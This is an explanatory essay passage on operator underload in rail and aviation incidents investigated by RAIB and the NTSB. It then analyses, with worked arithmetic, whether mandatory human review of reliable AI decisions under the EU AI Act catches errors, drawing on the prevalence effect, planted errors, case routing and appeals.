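The Notting Hill Gate accident on 31 January 2018 is closer to a failure of monitoring. An interlock stopped the train from moving if its doors were not fully closed, but it could reliably detect only objects at least 6 to 8 millimetres thick. The doors closed on a passenger's bag where it was about 3 millimetres thick. The operator was supposed to check five camera images on a screen in the cab for anything the interlock missed.

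RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station* (2018) uses data from the train's recorder to show that the train operator pressed the start buttons 8 to 10 seconds after the door-close button at each stop. This left him 5 to 7 seconds to check the screen and the signal, whereas earlier research on mainline trains recommended 10.5 seconds for four images alone. Twice on this journey, including at Notting Hill Gate, he tried to start before the train was able to move. The frequency of such early attempts in a sample of other operators' data was 0.09 per cent.

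RAIB saw this routine as a possible sign of the automatic responding that low workload can encourage. It also thought that a trapped passenger was easier to overlook because such incidents were rare. London Underground's risk assessments assumed about two every three years across the whole network. RAIB thought the nature of the task had probably combined with the limited view on the screen and the operator's reliance on other cues.

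Reliance on the interlock is a strong alternative explanation to underload. After the accident, the operator could not understand why the doors-closed light had come on with something caught in the doors. RAIB found that few staff seemed to know this could happen, and that training handbooks implied the train could move only if it was safe. An operator who believed this would have little reason to study the screen, even if he was alert.

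He may not have been underloaded at the station, either. He was conscious of keeping the service on time and liked to begin departure before a countdown in the cab reached zero. His stop at Notting Hill Gate lasted 23 seconds, the shortest of 16 that RAIB sampled, compared with an average of 32. The ride between stations may have been undemanding, but he was hurrying through a visual search when he missed the passenger.

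The screen probably made the passenger harder to see, because her image was close to the minimum size in London Underground's current standard. Other people on the platform may also have hidden her just before the train left. But according to RAIB's reconstruction, the operator had a clear view of her about seven seconds before departure. RAIB could not establish whether he failed to look carefully or looked straight at her without noticing. It ruled out fatigue and phone use.

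Young later made a firmer claim about this accident than RAIB had, writing in his ERA article that mental underload had seemingly affected the operator. RAIB had described the workload as relatively low compared with driving by hand and had listed several contributing factors.

A more recent accident shows that investigators can explain a similar lapse without mentioning workload. In November 2024, an Elizabeth line train at Ealing Broadway dragged a passenger about 12 metres along the platform by a hand caught in the doors. The summary of RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026) states that the driver had closed the doors while people were still getting on and off and did not know about the trapped hand, but it mentions neither underload nor automation.

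### From almost nothing to do to a sudden fault

An incident on the Jubilee line on 1 September 2018 is a better test of what happens when demand suddenly rises. RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) describes an automatically driven train whose doors opened at Finchley Road without a command from the operator. While dealing with the fault, he bypassed the interlock, and the train left with ten doorways open. It travelled for 56 seconds and reached 62 km/h with about 30 passengers on board, but nobody fell out.

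Young and Stanton's theory predicts this kind of failure, because the operator had to diagnose a fault after a long period with little to do. But he was also under time pressure, and RAIB thought his training might not have prepared him for the jump in workload. According to Railway Technology, a trade publication, RAIB concluded that low blood sugar, fatigue from his sleeping pattern and the sudden increase in workload had probably influenced him, separately or together. Young's ERA article attributes the operator's lapse to underload without mentioning fatigue or blood sugar.

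An operator who mishandles a fault after a period of automated driving might have made the same mistake after driving by hand if he had never practised dealing with that fault. To blame the earlier low workload, investigators would need to know how operators cope with the same fault after a busier period.

### Why accidents cannot show the size of the effect

Investigators study a quiet period only if something goes wrong in it. The Croydon driver had driven round the same curve at least 693 times since the beginning of 2015. If each trip included the same 49 quiet seconds, he had spent almost nine and a half hours in similar conditions without an accident. Low workload may have made the accident more likely, but it cannot by itself explain why the tram overturned that morning rather than on an earlier trip.

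To find out how much low workload raises the risk, researchers need to know how common it is. Suppose a share a of accidents happens in low-workload periods, which make up a share t of operating time. The accident rate in those periods, relative to the rate at other times, is:

relative rate = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Suppose investigators find that 80 per cent of accidents happened when workload was low. The figures are invented, but they show how little this tells us without the second share:

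| Share of operating time with low workload | Accident rate in low-workload periods, relative to other times |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times as high |
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 90% | Less than half as high |

If 90 per cent of a pilot's time is quiet, many accidents could happen in quiet periods even if those periods are relatively safe. Even a higher accident rate in quiet periods would not prove that low workload caused the accidents, because quiet periods may be more common at night or early in the morning, when people are tired.

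Investigators also infer underload after they know the outcome. At Croydon, RAIB analysed how much work each part of the route required and asked other drivers how much attention it took. This is reasonable evidence that demand was low, but nobody had measured the driver's attention. An investigator who finds both an undemanding task and a lapse can attribute the lapse to underload without showing that low demand caused it.

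### What recordings and incident reports add

Recorders can show what people did, often to the second. The Northwest flight data recorder showed that neither pilot had tried to use the radio, and the Central line recorder showed the operator's hurried routine at stations where nothing went wrong. The Central line data are more useful for studying underload because they cover ordinary work as well as the accident. With enough such data, researchers could compare how often people brake late or start too early after quiet periods and after busy ones.

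Operating companies do not always keep or use such data. The Croydon trams stored only three and a half to four hours of driving, and the operating company did not use the recordings to check its drivers, partly because it struggled to match them to places on the route. The Central line did not record the images on the cab screen, so RAIB had to reconstruct the driver's view with a computer model.

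Ordinary aircraft and train recorders don't show whether someone was paying attention. Sensors that track the body might eventually help, but in Bosch and colleagues' small trial of tired train drivers, only heart-rate variability and breathing changed as expected. Brain activity, sweating and blinking showed no clear pattern.

Incident reports could reveal lapses that did not end in an accident, but only if people file them. Some Croydon drivers told RAIB that they had braked hard or used the emergency brake to control their speed before the curve. None had told their managers, mainly because of some managers' perceived attitudes and fear of the consequences. RAIB's anonymous questionnaire revealed more of these lapses, but only 40 per cent of drivers returned it, and those who did may not have been typical.

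The causes recorded in a database may also hide lapses of attention. In 2016, a Northern line train caught a passenger in its doors at Bank station and dragged them a short distance. London Underground attributed the incident to "customer action" because the passenger was late getting off. RAIB reviewed the incident after a public appeal for witnesses and found no clear gap between this passenger and the people getting off just before. Anyone searching the company's records for lapses by train operators could easily have missed this incident. RAIB also used a confidential reporting service in its Notting Hill Gate investigation, but to find reports of camera faults, not to estimate how often operators lost attention.

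### What investigators recommended

After Notting Hill Gate, RAIB recommended that London Underground help operators of automatic trains stay attentive. It suggested more regular manual driving, extra activities focused on the task, or an alert when an operator tries to start the train too early. London Underground had already begun teaching new operators to use a form of spoken commentary to maintain concentration. RAIB saw some value in this but thought the company should address the problem through task design, much as Young prefers.

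The automatic system lets the Central line run up to 30 trains an hour through central London at peak times, which is not possible with manual driving. Operators therefore normally drive by hand only at weekends, and get the least practice during the busiest services.

RAIB recommended that Jubilee line operators practise handling faults in simulators and be given quick reference guides, to help them move from low workload to an unexpected burst of activity. RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2024) records that London Underground said it had completed this work, but this does not show that operators now handle faults better.

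After the Croydon tram accident, the first priority of RAIB's chief inspector was technology that intervenes when a tram approaches a hazard too fast. This would protect passengers whether the driver was underloaded, asleep or lost, so its success would not show which explanation was right.

The NTSB's response to the Northwest flight also did little to change the pilots' workload. MPR News' *NTSB seeks better communications after overflown flight* (2010) describes recommendations that controllers document their contact with pilots more reliably and begin emergency transmissions with the words "on guard". Delta, which had bought Northwest, planned to add a sound to some text messages. A sound might have alerted the two pilots, who were looking at their laptops, regardless of why they had stopped watching the instruments.

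## Does underload defeat mandatory human review of reliable AI decisions?

Mandatory review of a very reliable AI system may do little good, but underload is only one possible reason and probably not the main one. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide loan applications, and a reviewer has to approve each decision before it takes effect. If the system is right 999 times in 1,000, she may read files for a week without finding a mistake. But she still has many files to read, so she isn't short of work the way a driver on an empty motorway is.

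The objection to this arrangement runs as follows:

1. The more accurate an AI system is, the rarer its errors are.
2. People are bad at detecting rare errors.
3. So reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors as the system improves.
4. The reviewer remains responsible for the errors she misses.
5. Mandatory review therefore protects people less and less, while someone who could hardly have prevented the errors takes the blame.

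This argument applies Bainbridge's irony, which was about control rooms, to office work, and none of its premises is about underload. A reviewer might miss rare errors because she is bored, but also because she is in a hurry or has learned not to expect any.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a broader case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms. He also cites evidence that people often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. He worries mainly that human review makes bad algorithms look safe, whereas the objection above applies even to good ones.

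### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and migration among their uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to notice when the system behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

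Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a company could argue that checking a sample of decisions is enough for some systems. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

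According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on the companies that supply the systems and giving too little weight to design and context as causes of bias. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file may be unable to do much about automation bias, even if she knows all about it.

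These oversight duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as their deadline.

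Having a manager sign off on each decision may not free an employer from these duties. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the system's actual influence on the outcome matters under the Commission's draft guidance, and having a human formally make the final decision may not change that.

### Ten errors in 10,000 decisions

In this invented example, an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, which is 10 errors. A reviewer checks every decision, catches half of the errors, and wrongly reverses 1 per cent of the correct decisions. She therefore fixes 5 errors but introduces about 100 new ones, raising the total from 10 to about 105.

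Whether her work is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, reversing a correct decision counts as a loss of 1 point.

| Cost of an AI error that stands | Total cost without review | Total cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 105 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 600 |

If the two mistakes do about the same harm, the bank and its customers would be better off without her. For a police force that uses AI to match faces, however, arresting the wrong person may easily be more than 20 times as bad as rejecting a true match that officers could confirm in some other way.

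Let e be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review does more good than harm if an AI error costs more than this many times as much as a wrongful reversal:

break-even ratio = (1 − e) × f ÷ (e × h)

With h at 50 per cent and f at 1 per cent, the ratio climbs steeply as the AI improves:

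| AI error rate | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |

The reviewer is equally alert in every row, so reviewing a better system can do more harm than good even if her detection never declines.

Her wrongful reversals matter at least as much as the errors she misses. If she reversed only one correct decision in 10,000, she would fix five errors and spoil one correct decision, and the break-even ratio would fall to 0.2. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch cannot tell whether they reverse few correct decisions or many, and Green's evidence on harmful overrides is a reason not to assume they reverse few.

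The same arithmetic applies to the two-person rule for biometric matches. If each person independently lets half of the false matches through, a quarter will get past both, so they stop 7.5 of the 10. But they also block about 200 true matches, because either of them can reject one. The rule is better than no check if a false match does more than about 27 times as much harm as a blocked true one, which may well be so when an arrest depends on the match. However, the calculation assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent. If the system's good record has made both of them trust it, they may miss the same false matches.

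### Why people miss rare errors

The best evidence that rarity makes people miss things comes from visual search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported an experiment in which people looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

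Experts doing their normal jobs also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The radiologists had plenty to do in both settings, so underload probably doesn't explain the difference.

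In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity and attributed the effect to a more cautious criterion, like the one people develop in long watches.

Caution could make the reviewer in the example more useful. If she could tell wrong decisions from correct ones as well as before, but reversed only 0.1 per cent of the correct ones, the formula for d' implies that she would catch 22 per cent of the errors instead of half. She would fix about two errors and spoil 10 correct decisions, and the break-even ratio would fall from 20 to 4.5. Under most assumptions about how harmful each kind of mistake is, she would be a better reviewer than before, although someone who saw only her detection rate would conclude that she had become much worse.

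Some misses are also easy to undo. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that people searching for rare targets often realised at once that they had responded too quickly, and caught many of these mistakes if they could correct their last response. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people missed many rare targets in simulated baggage searches even when they could correct themselves. An undo button therefore seems worth having, but it won't solve the problem in more complicated searches.

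It is uncertain how large the prevalence effect would be in loan review, because a reviewer may have to reason about income and debts instead of spotting a weapon in a picture. People can also miss AI errors that are common. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The wrong suggestions seem to have influenced how they judged the images, which neither rarity nor underload would explain.

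### Reviewers who are bored and reviewers who are rushed

Few researchers have followed people who oversee AI as part of their ordinary work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course's 159 students did weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. The tutors read anonymised records of these conversations and had to comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five each week.

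The tutors described the work as "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They generally found the amount manageable but complained that it did not seem worth the effort. They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and the assistant's instructions changed in response only once. They were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

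In week 9, the researchers gave the tutors new tools, including a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones. The tutors liked both. Nearly all felt more capable afterwards, but they still found the task repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered.

The study suggests that reviewers can be very bored even when the job keeps them reading. It does not show that boredom makes them miss errors, because Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. That would have been hard to measure without an agreed standard for what counted as an error. The loan example has the same problem, since it depends on everyone knowing which 10 decisions are wrong.

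Faas and colleagues contrast this kind of work with watching an AI system live, which is mostly uneventful and lets attention drift. Reading records afterwards is more eventful but also more repetitive. Most research on underload concerns live monitoring, so it should apply fairly directly to someone watching an AI agent operate a computer for hours, but less directly to someone reviewing a queue of files.

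Other reviewers have too many cases. Discussing Google's email spam protection, Green observed that the human overseers are "on a tight schedule" (summarised in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Computer security teams are an extreme case. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), who propose that cyber-defence operators review sample cases, cite figures from 2023 in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and reported that 83 per cent were false alarms. Analysts in this position learn to ignore whole classes of alert because the machine is so often wrong, which is nearly the reverse of the problem in the objection.

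A reviewer can be constantly busy and still encounter errors very rarely. If the loan reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 10,000 files, she works for 500 hours and encounters an error about once every 50 hours. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she finishes in 56 hours and encounters one every five or six hours, but she has little chance of recognising it.

The remedy depends on whether a reviewer is rushed or underloaded. A rushed reviewer needs fewer files or more time, and extra exercises to keep her alert would make things worse. An underloaded reviewer needs more to do, so giving her fewer files would not help. An organisation could test whether its reviewers are rushed by giving some of them, chosen at random, twice as long for each case. If they caught more errors than the others without reversing more correct decisions, they had been rushed. If they did no better, the cause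 might be boredom, a habit of expecting no errors, or a lack of the information needed to recognise one.

### Planting errors

If people miss errors because they are rare, one remedy is to make errors more common. Software in airport baggage scanners does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then showing the screener that the weapon was fake. A bank could likewise add 100 deliberately wrong decisions to the 10,000 real ones, raising the share of errors from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. It would have to remove the planted decisions before they reached any customer.

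Planted errors also help the bank measure how well a reviewer detects errors. If she catches 5 of 10 real errors, her true detection rate could be from about 19 to 81 per cent, and in practice the bank would not know that there had been 10. If she catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent.

But a reviewer who expects more errors will also reverse more correct decisions. If planted errors moved the cautious reviewer back to her original criterion, she would fix about three more real errors and wrongly reverse about 90 more correct decisions. That would be worthwhile only if an AI error did more than about 32 times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. Planted errors would be more worthwhile if they also kept her attention from lapsing, because she could then catch more errors without becoming more willing to reverse decisions.

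The fakes also have to resemble real errors. It's easy to make an applicant's income wrong by a factor of ten, and reviewers will soon learn to look for that, but they may learn nothing about mistakes that nobody at the bank has thought of. Wolfe and colleagues found an alternative that doesn't require adding fakes to the real work. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target when they returned to searching for rare ones.

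### Checking fewer decisions

Errors that are rare overall can be common in some groups of cases. Suppose that 5 of the 10 errors are in 100 unusual applications, such as those from people with irregular incomes, so that one decision in 20 is wrong in that group. A reviewer who sees only these 100 files, and is no more accurate than before, will on average fix 2.5 errors and wrongly change about one correct decision. She will probably do better, because errors are no longer rare among her files and she has far more time for each one.

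Sending uncertain cases to people is therefore one of the strongest replies to the objection, if someone can tell which cases are uncertain. An AI system's own confidence is an imperfect guide, since the system may be confidently wrong, and nobody would look at the other five errors. Conklin and colleagues point out that such schemes also assume that a reviewer's capacity never changes. Their system would estimate a submarine operator's load from the vessel's depth, its manoeuvres and the number of ships nearby, but nobody has tested it yet.

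Random audits can find errors that this kind of routing misses, but they are not much good at rescuing individuals. If an auditor carefully examines 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, there is about a 35 per cent chance that her sample contains none of the 10 errors. If the system deteriorates and gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the same sample will contain about 20 errors, and she will almost certainly notice. By then, some of the people affected may already have lost a loan or a job. Audits are therefore much better suited to decisions that the organisation can still put right than to harms such as a false arrest.

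Rotation is cheaper, but there is less reason to expect much from it. Shorter turns should help if lapses build up over a session, though each reviewer would still hardly ever see an error. The tutors Faas and colleagues studied already combined oversight with teaching and still found the oversight dull. Having reviewers decide some cases themselves before they see the AI's answer may be more useful. This would keep them in practice, and a reviewer who has reached her own conclusion is less likely to adopt the AI's mistake.

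### Responsibility without control

A defender of mandatory review could accept that reviewers catch few errors and still want a person to be responsible for each decision, so that somebody can explain it, hear a complaint and reverse it. But Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can come to absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

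One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The automatic safety systems started, but a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a reading that misled them into thinking there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

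Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. They overrode a machine that was doing the right thing, which is the opposite of missing a machine's error. But in both cases, other people had decided what the operator could see and how much time she had. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file and no access to the applicant's bank statements is in a similar position, and blaming her for a bad loan decision would not help prevent the next one.

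Appeals are a better argument for keeping people involved, because the people affected by a decision look for the errors. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 applicants appeal, including 6 of the 10 whom the system got wrong. Errors would then be present in 6 per cent of the reviewer's cases, 60 times the rate among all applicants, and each applicant would tell her what to look for. She would no longer have to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

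Green warns that appeal after the fact has limits too. Applicants may not know that an AI system was involved or have time to challenge it, and nobody appeals when a bank approves a loan it should have refused. He proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could examine both. For a system like the one in the example, the agency would have to measure beforehand how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse.
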